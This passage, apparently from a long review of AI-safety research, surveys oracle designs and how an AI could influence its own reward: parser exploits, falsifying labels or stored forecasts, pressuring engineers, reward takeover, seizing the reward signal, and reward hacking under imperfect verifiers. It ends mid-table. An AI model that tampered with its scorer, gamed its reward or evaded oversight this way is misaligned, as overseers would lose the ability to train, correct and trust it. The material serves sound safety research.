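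Dai later extended the idea to newspapers and journals, partly to get early warning of disasters. Dai also pointed out that the oracle has no incentive to predict a disaster that would destroy the scorer, because it would never receive a reward for that prediction. People who read its forecast of next month's newspapers might therefore feel safer than they should.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wanted to use the oracle to help people with questions too hard for them to answer alone. If an erasure happens, a person answers the question *Q* and may consult the oracle *M* about smaller questions. The scorer then calculates the loss

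*d*(*H*(*Q*|*M*), *M*(*Q*)),

where *H*(*Q*|*M*) is the person's answer with the oracle's help, *M*(*Q*) is the oracle's own answer to the main question, and *d* measures how far apart two pieces of text are. Hubinger thought that such a measure would not be hard to build with the tools of 2019. He said openly that training might not produce a model with the intended goal, but he didn't discuss whether the oracle could attack the measure.

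Commenters found that, even with a perfect measure of distance, the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that same argument. A person who consulted the oracle about a smaller question would read the argument and return it as the answer to the main question. The oracle would have predicted this, so the distance between the two texts would be zero. This is reward gaming, because the texts would match whether or not either was a good answer.

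Hubinger considered giving the reward only when the answers to all the smaller questions were erased too. This removes the oracle's influence on the person but makes rewards rare. If each answer has a 1 percent chance of being erased, the answers to a main question and two smaller ones would all be erased only once in a million attempts. Dai added that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand, which quickly becomes impossible as the tree grows.

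Another entry asked the oracle to forecast questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and scored it by the points it would have earned there. This scorer needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, but it can't reward an oracle for writing a useful research paper. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong said that the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle asked it what people would have achieved by doing difficult work themselves, and Dai won the prize for that design. So the questions Armstrong found most useful were mostly ones where the scorer has to compare long texts.

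Both winning entries for the low-bandwidth oracle used human judges. In Dai's entry, the oracle gives the location of evidence of a serious crime, and its reward increases with how serious the crime turns out to be. The user William_S proposed that the oracle choose one line of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI. People would spend equal time thinking about that criticism and a random one, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful.

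Limiting an oracle to short answers doesn't protect its judges from other agents. Dai also proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to choose the best course of action from a list, with a reward that depends on how people later judge the consequences. A commenter imagined a case where a hostile AI is about to emerge and one of the options would stop it. The oracle would do better to recommend a different option, because the hostile AI could then take over and give it the maximum reward.

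A user called cousin_it won $150 for finding a similar problem with counterfactual oracles. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict a message they will write in a week, and promise that if its answer is erased, they will make the message as useful as they can to their past selves. By the time they write it, they may have read a prediction from another oracle that looks a week further ahead, and so on. A hostile AI that arises years later could pass a message back along this chain, even though each scorer only checks one week's prediction. The remedy reached in the discussion was to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever one that looks *N* days ahead has an erasure.

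### Estimates of harm as a gate

In the remaining designs, the scorer works mainly as a filter. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI in 2024. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as three components. A world model predicts what an action will lead to, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether the action would violate it. A box that releases only outputs with a formal proof of safety is a strict version of the same idea.

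Here the verifier is the scorer, and its approval is only as reliable as the specification and the world model. For example, a verifier might check a factory robot's movements against a specification that forbids hitting a person. If the world model leaves out the cleaners who come in at night, the verifier will correctly approve a movement that injures one of them. Bengio and colleagues say it remains open whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

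Their own paper deals with the case where nobody knows which world model is right. They compare the candidate models, which they call theories, to a committee whose members disagree about how dangerous an action is. Averaging the members' estimates could hide a warning from a minority who turn out to be right. If one theory has a 90 percent chance of being true and implies a risk of 1 percent, and another has a 10 percent chance and implies a risk of 40 percent, the average risk is 4.9 percent. A filter with a 5 percent limit would allow the action if it used the average, but would block it if it used the most pessimistic plausible theory.

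A number α between 0 and 1 determines how cautious this filter is. The filter goes through the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and every theory ranked above it. In the example, it keeps the pessimistic theory when α is 0.05 and drops it when α is 0.2. Bengio and colleagues prove that, for a small enough α, the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps will very probably be at least as high as the true risk. The proof assumes that the true theory is among the candidates.

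The filter was tested on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions with unknown payoffs for up to 25 steps. A payoff above a certain limit counted as an explosion and ended the run, so the agent's search for high payoffs conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 runs, when α was close to 0, the filter blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, the filter blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the filter did about as well as averaging the theories.

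Even a filter that used the true risks allowed many explosions when its limit was 10 percent per action, because the risk accumulates over many actions. Taking 25 actions with a 10 percent risk each gives a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion. The agent did not try to fool the filter, so the experiment measures the downside of caution, not resistance to attack.

Bengio and colleagues do discuss tampering theoretically. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the record shows harm. As long as the record is accurate, both fit the data equally well. If an agent corrupts the record, the new data will support the theory about the record, and the filter will learn to ignore harm that nobody logs. They propose keeping both theories and blocking an action if either predicts harm, with tampering itself counted as a harm. This might prevent the first instance of tampering,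 but it becomes reliable only as α approaches 0, and in the experiment the filter blocked nearly every action at those values.

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI is a larger project built on the same idea. It is meant to explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests using it as a guardrail for other AIs. Scientist AI would list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if that probability is too high. It would also reject requests based on contradictory or extremely unlikely assumptions, where its estimates could be badly wrong. A second copy could check the first one's answers, although the two copies would probably share many blind spots.

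In the version that the group published in July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set amount or more, compared with withholding it. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that harm happens to the probability that it doesn't. An answer that raises the risk from 1 to 2 percent increases the log-odds by about 0.70, while one that raises it from 50 to 51 percent increases them by only 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would block the first answer and release the second, though both add one percentage point of risk.

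The same model produces the answer and estimates the harm it would do, so nothing independent stands between the AI and its scorer. The group's case for trusting it rests on training. A dangerous model would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The group argues that very few models do this by chance, and that training has no reason to favour them because it never rewards a model for what its answers cause. It proves that the probability of getting a dangerous model is at most

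*C* × *R*.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous models at any level of training loss before training begins, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number for a real system, and the argument that they are small is less rigorous than the proof.

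Bengio's group is unusually explicit about these assumptions. The designers have to define harm, and the group says that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It thinks an imperfect definition is enough here because the definition affects only the guardrail, not the model's training. The guardrail also relies on it being safe to withhold an answer, which may not be the case if, for example, the answer is a flood warning. The analysis doesn't cover honest mistakes or questions designed to mislead the model.

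That last exclusion matters most when the guardrail is used to control another AI. An agent seeking approval has an incentive to look for an action that the guardrail wrongly classifies as safe. The 2024 paper listed this as an open problem, and the 2026 proof covers a model that goes wrong by itself, not one that faces an intelligent opponent.

### A person inside the box

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proposes a very different design, in which the agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a person who talks to it and enters its rewards. The person can't leave without ending the episode, and the agent is designed to maximize only the rewards it gets before the episode ends.

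The agent could easily manipulate this scorer by flattering the person, lying, or promising a bribe, so a high reward is weak evidence that its answers are good. But the agent can't affect anything outside the room during the episode, and nothing outside can increase its reward after the episode ends. It therefore gains nothing by using the person to acquire power outside the room.

The boxed agent depends on the walls of the room, whereas the counterfactual oracle depends on the integrity of a machine. The boxed agent must also be trained to have no interest in later episodes. Its designers can tolerate a bad scorer as far as escape is concerned, but they must still worry about what the person does with a bad answer after leaving the room.

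| Design | What the scorer compares | Who could influence it | What failure would cause | Do the designers state the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth oracle | The chosen item's result with the results of other items | People who act on the answer, human judges, the oracle | Self-fulfilling or harmful recommendations | No |
| Counterfactual oversight | Predicted feedback with a person's real feedback | The person, the system under review | Bad decisions that nobody reviews | Yes |
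| Dai's forum predictions | Predicted posts with real ones | Authors, voters, the oracle through its text | Manipulative posts, or attacks on the similarity model | Yes |
| Hubinger's predicted answers | The oracle's answer with a person's | The oracle, through its answers to smaller questions | Persuasive arguments instead of correct answers | Not for the distance measure |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Predicted outcomes with a safety specification | Whoever builds the world model or writes the specification | Approval of a dangerous action | Partly, by naming what the verifier relies on |
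| Scientist AI guardrail | Estimated harm with a threshold | Whoever defines harm, an agent looking for loopholes | Release of a dangerous answer or action | Yes |
| Boxed agent | None; a person chooses the reward | The agent, by persuasion | High rewards for bad answers, but no motive to seek power outside | Yes, for the sealed room |

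## At what points can an AI influence its own score?

Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the scorer as one component that an oracle either can or can't manipulate. In a working system, the scorer would be a chain of programs, records and people, and an oracle might be able to interfere with any of them.

### The path of one forecast

Suppose the oracle forecasts a profit of 6 and an erasure happens. The episode ends only when the scorer gives the reward three months later, so an oracle that cares about its score in this episode has a reason to care about anything that could affect that score before then.

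The forecast first reaches a parser, the code that turns the oracle's output into a number. The oracle could interfere by producing an output that makes the parser do something else, much as certain moves in Super Mario World make the game run arbitrary code. This requires a flaw in the parser and an output long enough to exploit it, but for some flaws a very short output is enough. For example, standard computer arithmetic includes a special value called "not a number", and checking whether it is greater than 5 always returns "no", so a rule that penalizes only errors greater than 5 would let it pass. If the oracle can only choose one of 1,000 fixed values, there is almost nothing left to parse, but the chosen value still has to go through the rest of the system.

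The comparison code only has to calculate the negative squared error. People can check such short code line by line, so to influence the score at this point, the oracle would have to alter the code or the memory in which it runs. It could do that if the oracle and the scorer shared a machine with the wrong permissions, or if it found a flaw in the barrier between them. Even correct code gives a perfect score to any forecast that matches the label it receives, including when that label is false.

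The label comes from outside, for instance from the company's published accounts by way of a financial database. The oracle could interfere by falsifying the figure in the database, getting the company to misreport its profit, or changing the profit itself. Since nobody reads an erased forecast, the oracle would need another way to affect the world, or an ally already there. Designers can require a digital signature, which proves who published the accounts but not that they are true.

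The system has to store the forecast as well as the score. Suppose an oracle forecasts 6 and the company later reports 8. If the oracle could change its stored forecast to 8, it would get a perfect score even though the data were genuine and the scoring code worked. It would need write access to the storage and some way to act months after answering. A paused oracle could not act then unless it had left a program behind. Storage that nobody can overwrite would prevent this tampering, but people would still decide which records count.

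The people who can affect an oracle's score include engineers who restart failed jobs, correct faulty scores and change data suppliers. An oracle could try to persuade, bribe or threaten them if it could reach them. Erasing its answers should prevent this, but if an answer crashes the scorer, an engineer may look for the cause and read the erased answer. Even if every engineer is careful and honest, the company that runs the oracle could be sold, or a government could seize its machines.

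The last point is the training update, which changes the oracle according to its score. An oracle with enough access could block the update or edit its own parameters. Without that access, it could still choose answers that steer how training changes it, but only if it understood its training and had goals that extended beyond the episode. Even if the update is secure, the oracle still learns from whatever score it receives, including a false one.

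An attacker needs only one weak point. If each of these six points independently had a 2 percent chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 11 percent.

### Tampering with the function, the feedback or the input

Everitt and colleagues classify interference by which part of the reward process it changes. At time *t* the world is in state *S*ₜ and the agent receives

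*R*ₜ = *R*(*S*ₜ; Θₜ),

where Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function that is running at that moment. The intended reward is *R*(*S*ₜ; Θ\*), which uses the settings that the designers wanted. The running settings can change from one step to the next, and the agent's actions are among the things that can change them. Designers rely on certain conditions to keep the two sets of settings together, for example that nobody edits the program. The agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the settings by breaking one of these conditions.

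The paper's example is a small grid world in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. One switch sets whether each diamond there counts as +1 or −1, and a second switch does the same for rocks. Both switches start with the wrong values, so the agent earns reward for rocks. The agent can visit the user to have them corrected, but it can also flip them itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both switches to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3, while the intended reward is −1.

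Many reward functions learn from human feedback, so an agent can also corrupt that feedback. Everitt and colleagues call this feedback tampering and count it as a form of reward function tampering. They imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to send itself an update that always gives the maximum reward.

Input tampering falsifies the information that the reward function receives, without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have reached its destination, and then stop driving. In another version of the grid world, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues count a change to the inputs as tampering only if it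 falls outside the range that the designers intended, so a robot that turns its head to change its camera's view is not tampering.

If an agent shares its camera with the reward function, tampering with the camera also stops the agent from seeing where it is going. The profit oracle doesn't have this problem, because the scorer reads the label from a separate source, which the oracle can falsify without affecting its own observations.

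An AI can raise its score by exploiting an error it didn't cause. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues study agents that can find states where an existing sensor error gives the maximum reward although the true reward is small. Traditional training methods perform poorly in this situation, even under strong simplifying assumptions.

The points on the profit oracle's path fit this scheme roughly as follows.

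| Point on the path | What interference changes | Kind of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Parser and comparison code | The program that calculates the reward | Reward function |
| Stored score | The program's output | Reward function |
| People who correct the scorer | The corrections they make | Feedback |
| Label and stored forecast | The data that the program reads | Input |
| Training update | How the oracle changes after a given reward | Not covered |

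### Reading an incentive from a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows how a decision can affect a reward. Squares represent the AI's decisions, diamonds represent the quantity it maximises, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow from one shape to another means that the first can affect the second. A dotted arrow runs to a decision from something the AI knows when it makes that decision.

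Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive as a reason to influence something as a means to reward. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive on a given thing exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that thing to the reward. In their example, a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. A path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable. Designers can remove this path by basing the reward on the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, but they then have to trust that model.

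For a published profit forecast, the diagram contains the path

forecast → profit → reward,

and also an arrow straight from the forecast to the reward, because the scorer compares the forecast with the profit.

Under the formal definition, an AI has an incentive to influence something if its reward would change when its decision affected that thing differently and everything else stayed the same. For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the best public forecast is 10.5, which comes true and has an error of zero. If the profit responded as if the oracle had announced 6, while the scorer still compared it with 10.5, the profit would be 7.8 and the reward would be −(7.8 − 10.5)² = −7.29. The reward changes, so the oracle has an incentive to influence the profit. In an erased episode, the profit is 6 whatever forecast we imagine, so the reward doesn't change and the oracle has no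 such incentive.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the counterfactual oracle as a twin diagram, which shows two versions of the world. In the actual world people read the forecast, so it can affect the profit, but that profit doesn't affect the reward. In the counterfactual world the profit does affect the reward, but nobody reads the forecast, so it can't affect that profit. The forecast therefore can't influence the reward through the profit in either world. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result with two separate diagrams. In "read mode" the oracle can influence the world but always gets a reward of 0, and in "reward mode" it would gain from influencing the world but can't.

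These diagrams leave out the scoring machine. If we add its program as another circle, the oracle's incentives depend on whether an arrow runs from the forecast to that circle. Designers can't remove every path through the scorer, because an honest forecast also has to affect the reward. They need an arrow from the forecast to the stored answer, but none from the forecast to the program. Whether the hardware works that way is an engineering question that designers have to settle before they draw the diagram.

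The diagram can rule out an incentive when a path is missing, but it can't confirm that one exists or show how strong it would be. The method also assumes that the AI chooses well, so it is little help in analysing one that makes mistakes, breaks down or responds to inputs designed to confuse it.

### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu gave the best-known example of false measurements in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI operates the locks, robot arms and other devices of a vault that holds a diamond. The owners can't follow its more elaborate plans, so they judge each plan by whether a camera still shows the diamond at the end. A plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief carries the real one away therefore scores as well as a plan that protects the diamond.

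Extra cameras make this harder, but a capable enough AI could look for a plan that fools all of them. The AI may well know that the diamond is gone, because it needs an accurate model of the vault to plan. The owners could therefore use cases where they are sure of the right answer to train a "reporter", an extra component that answers questions about what the AI knows. But two very different reporters would pass this training. One describes what is in the AI's model of the vault, and the other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. They disagree only when the camera is wrong in a way that people can't detect, and the owners have no correct labels for those cases. Designers face a similar difficulty when they try to distinguish an oracle that minimises its actual loss from one that minimises the computed loss.

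For the profit oracle, the published accounts have the same role as the camera. If a company earns 2 but reports 6, the scorer gives full marks to a forecast of 6. This is tampering only if the oracle helped to cause the false report. If the managers falsified the accounts on their own, the oracle correctly predicted its label, and the mistake was to treat reported profit as real profit.

### When someone else will control the label

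An oracle can also gain from a false label it did nothing to cause. In Wei Dai's example, a hostile government or AI is expected to control the reward by the time the label is due. Dai calls this reward takeover.

This can benefit the hostile party even though nobody reads the answers that earn a reward, because the oracle has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will happen. If it gives the hostile party's preferred answer to earn a reward in the rare erased episodes, it also gives that answer in all the episodes where people read it and act on it.

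A small calculation shows how likely the takeover would have to be. Let *p* be the oracle's estimate of its probability, and suppose that the hostile party would pay 1 for its preferred answer and 0 for anything else. Without a takeover, an honest answer scores *s* on average and the preferred answer scores *t*. The oracle does better with the preferred answer when

*p* > (*s* − *t*)/(1 + *s* − *t*).

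If *s* is 0.8 and the preferred answer would otherwise score 0, *p* must be above 44 percent. If the hostile party wants only a slightly distorted forecast, which would otherwise score 0.75, *p* only has to be above about 5 percent. A party that asks for small distortions could therefore influence even an oracle that thinks a takeover is unlikely.

A causal influence diagram would not reveal this problem. The diagram need not contain an arrow from the forecast to the takeover or the label, so the oracle may have no incentive to influence either. It is predicting its label, as its designers intended. The problem can arise even if the takeover never happens, as long as the oracle expects it. Dai describes a stranger version in which the oracle comes to believe it is in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at a particular moment.

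All this requires an oracle that reasons about who will produce its score. A small network that has only learned to match a company's number to a profit figure wouldn't reason this way. Researchers disagree about whether training would give a much more capable system an interest in its own reward.

### Would a trained system want the reward itself?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how it receives its reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent can suppose that its reward is the number on the box or the number the camera sees, and its experience so far fits both ideas. They write that "no observation can refute" the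 suspicion that the signal was the goal all along. The agent could test the two ideas by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It would then receive a reward of 1 and learn that it can raise its reward by covering the box.

The argument makes six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its unknown environment.
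2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands what it can gain by learning more.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the hypothesis that its designers intended over the one about the physical signal.
4. Finding out which hypothesis is right costs it little.
5. If it has a rich enough choice of actions, some way to take control of the signal probably exists.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

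Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent a motive to intervene, and 5 and 6 give it the means. After taking control, the agent could still make its future reward slightly more certain by acquiring more resources and removing anyone who might interfere. In an article for The Decoder, a technology news site, the three researchers concluded that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

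Oracle designs challenge some of these assumptions. An oracle that can only name one of 1,000 numbers has few actions to choose from, which weakens assumption 5. An oracle whose goal covers only the current episode gains nothing from reward in later ones. Cohen and colleagues discuss such short horizons, training an AI to imitate people, and several other methods as possible ways to avoid the problem, and they have concerns about each.

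Alex Turner, who had questioned Dai's confidence in a simple scorer in 2019, argued in 2022 that trained systems would probably not have reward as their main goal. In the kind of reinforcement learning he had in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and collecting rubbish, because it was using them just before the reward. The robot may later understand that it could get reward by pressing the button itself. But it would also understand that this would train it to press buttons instead of collecting rubbish, and a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to avoid that.

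One reply is that training selects systems for high reward, so it should produce systems that want reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't make that their overriding aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and that goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that seek red objects just as much as it favours robots that seek reward.

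The disagreement is mostly about assumption 3 and about which systems the argument covers. Turner accepts that an idealised agent whose program explicitly searches for the actions with the highest reward would take control of the reward signal, but doubts that trained neural networks resemble such an agent. The writer Gwern Branwen disagrees and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of training algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum. By 2025 Turner had also become less confident in one premise of the 2022 argument, that systems develop other goals before they know what reward is. A language model has read about reward before this kind of training begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

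Turner's argument gives only limited reason to think a scorer is safe. A system that cares about something other than reward might still take control of the scorer to stop training from changing its goals. And a system that has successfully tampered during training may have learned to do it again, whether or not it wants reward for its own sake. Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that a capable oracle that has never tampered should do so once it finds a safe opportunity, while Turner's implies that it might never be motivated to.

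To find out which account fits a trained system, researchers would have to separate the reward from the task, for example by offering an oracle a choice between an accurate forecast that earns nothing and a high score that requires no forecast. Turner has said that a refutation would require the system to choose the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks, after ordinary training and without instructions to maximise reward. The system would also have to interfere with the reward signal itself. Hard-coding a test's expected answers into a program wouldn't count, because a system that had merely learned to pass tests would do that too.

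In a further test, researchers could tell an oracle that its score now comes from a different record, and watch what it does before any more training. An oracle that wants reward should try to edit the new record at once, whereas one that only has a habit of editing the old record should keep editing it. However, a capable oracle might recognise either experiment and behave well because it expects people to be watching, so researchers could conclude less from honest behaviour than from tampering.

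## What goes wrong when the scorer works as built but measures the wrong thing?

Even if an AI has no way to tamper with its scorer, the scorer may accept wrong answers and reject right ones, because it checks something slightly different from what the designers wanted. The amount of harm depends on how often the AI is right and on whether training pushes it towards mistakes the scorer misses.

### Why accepted answers to hard questions are less reliable

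Let *p* be the share of an AI's answers that are right, and suppose the scorer accepts right answers at rate *t* and wrong ones at rate *f*. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a scorer accepts every right answer and only 1 percent of wrong ones. If the AI is right 30 percent of the time, about 98 percent of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 1 percent of the time, the figure drops to about 50 percent, and if it is right once in a thousand attempts, to about 9 percent. The scorer is equally good in all three cases, because acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 100 here. When questions are hard enough, the odds start so low that most accepted answers are still wrong.

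An AI that is right 1 percent of the time can keep producing answers until one passes, but that answer will still be wrong about half the time. For accepted answers to be right 98 percent of the time again, the designers would need a scorer that accepts only about one in 5,000 wrong answers.

They would also struggle to confirm that they had one. Even if the scorer rejected all 1,000 wrong answers in a test, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, only 77 percent of accepted answers to the hard questions would be right. This is awkward for oracle designs, because people want a very capable oracle mainly for questions they can't answer themselves.

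*f* is an average over the wrong answers the AI gives, although the formula treats it as a fixed property of the scorer. If training shifts the AI's mistakes from ones the scorer catches to ones it misses, *f* rises even though the scorer has not changed.

### When is an imperfect measure safe to optimise?

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks one way of behaving, *A*, above another, *B*, while the true reward ranks *B* above *A*. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and an AI that raises its proxy score never lowers its true reward.

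Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth 2. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between. The proxy still leaves out the kitchen, but it never gives the worse of two plans a higher score.

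This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads. It then earns 0.5 on average by both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward, so the worse robot now gets the higher proxy score.

The main theorem shows that this is general. If the AI can vary the probabilities of its actions continuously, even within a small range, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. This remains true if we consider only behaviour that scores close to the maximum, or only behaviour that is almost free of randomness. The result is relevant to language models because they normally sample their words from a probability distribution, although the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

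Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the list of behaviours is finite, but Skalse and colleagues stated this result slightly too broadly. With only two behaviours, for instance, a proxy that tells them apart can only agree or disagree with the true reward about which is better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring the behaviours to differ in more than one direction.

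The remaining exception is narrow. It covers the profit oracle only if its designers want nothing except a small squared error against the reported profit, because the scorer then measures exactly what they want and the theorem is no obstacle. If they want forecasts that help them invest well, the squared error is a proxy again.

The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy can count as hackable just because it underrates some behaviour that the AI would never find. For example, they say a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. A hackable proxy therefore need not lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference behaviour is hackable only if the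 AI that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference. This is more useful to most designers, but to apply it they need to know what behaviour training will find as well as the formula for the reward.

### How the damage grows with optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a system optimises a proxy. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They had it compare pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

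They did this in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the gold score:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* sampling,

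*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here *d* measures how far the optimised system's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would make the answers worse.

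The best-of-*n* formula, derived from data with up to 1,000 answers, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping the training early.

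The true score falls only if the proxy is wrong in some systematic way that optimisation can find. Gao and colleagues suggest, for example, that a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Random errors alone would only make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real on average.

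*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, so designers can't avoid the problem by removing the explicit scorer. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it either, and may have made it worse.

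These curves are useful mainly for their shape. The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold once models could manipulate a scorer deliberately. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the curves leave out any difference between its scores and people's judgements. Learned scorers like these are an obvious source of systematic error, but a scorer written in a few lines of code can have the same fault.

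### A scorer that checks only the last two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study scorers that only accept or reject. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, an automatic check supplies the reward, for example by running a program against tests. They assume the scorer accepts every right answer and some wrong ones, which they call hacks.

Let *a* be the share of answers that the scorer accepts, and *h* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of all answers that are right is then *a*(1 − *h*). In their idealised model of training, *a* never falls, but this says nothing about *h*. If *a* rises from 70 to 80 percent while *h* rises from 30 to 50 percent, the share of right answers drops from 49 to 40 percent. In general, right answers become rarer whenever

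*a* · *h*′ > (1 − *h*) · *a*′,

where *h*′ and *a*′ are the rates at which *h* and *a* are changing.

Whether *h* grows depends on how the model's parameters connect the different kinds of answer. Let *u*, *v* and *w* be the directions in which a small change to the parameters most increases the probability of right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers respectively. The share of errors among accepted answers grows exactly when

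(*v* − *u*) · (*u* − *w*) + *h*|*v* − *u*|² > 0.

The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers. It can also be negative, and then it works against the errors. The second term is never negative and increases with *h*, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. In the simplest case, the model has one answer of each kind and a separate parameter for each. Whichever accepted answer starts out more likely then increases its lead over the other, because training reinforces it more often.

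Nobody can tell from the training record alone that a scorer is measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the scorer accepts two answers, and only one of them is right. The record contains the questions, the answers, the rewards and every change to the model, and it would look the same if the other answer were the right one. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can be guaranteed to find the accepted errors, or to make them rarer without also losing right answers. More data from the same scorer doesn't help, but knowledge of the task from another source can, because it may show which accepted answers are impossible.

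They propose getting that knowledge from audits, which determine whether an accepted answer is right. Their method changes the model to make the errors found in audits less likely. Before applying the change, it removes any part that would alter the overall acceptance rate, so any probability taken from errors goes to right answers. They prove that errors become rarer and right answers more common if the audits cover every accepted error and the correction is strong enough. They also give an upper bound on the share of errors, and this bound falls as the correction gets stronger.

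One experiment tested this by giving a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, a digit-replacement task. Each question contains six digits, all 1s or 2s, and a rule that replaces each digit with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, then 122112 becomes 211212212112. The scorer checks only the last pair. Each question also includes a hint with the correct last pair and at least one mistake before it, so a model that copies the hint always passes with a wrong answer.

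The model first learned from examples, of which 30 percent were right, 30 percent copied the hint and 40 percent failed the check. It then went through 20 rounds of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question. The table gives averages over five runs of each kind of training, measured on separate test questions.

| Training | Accepted | Right |
|---|---|---|
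| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
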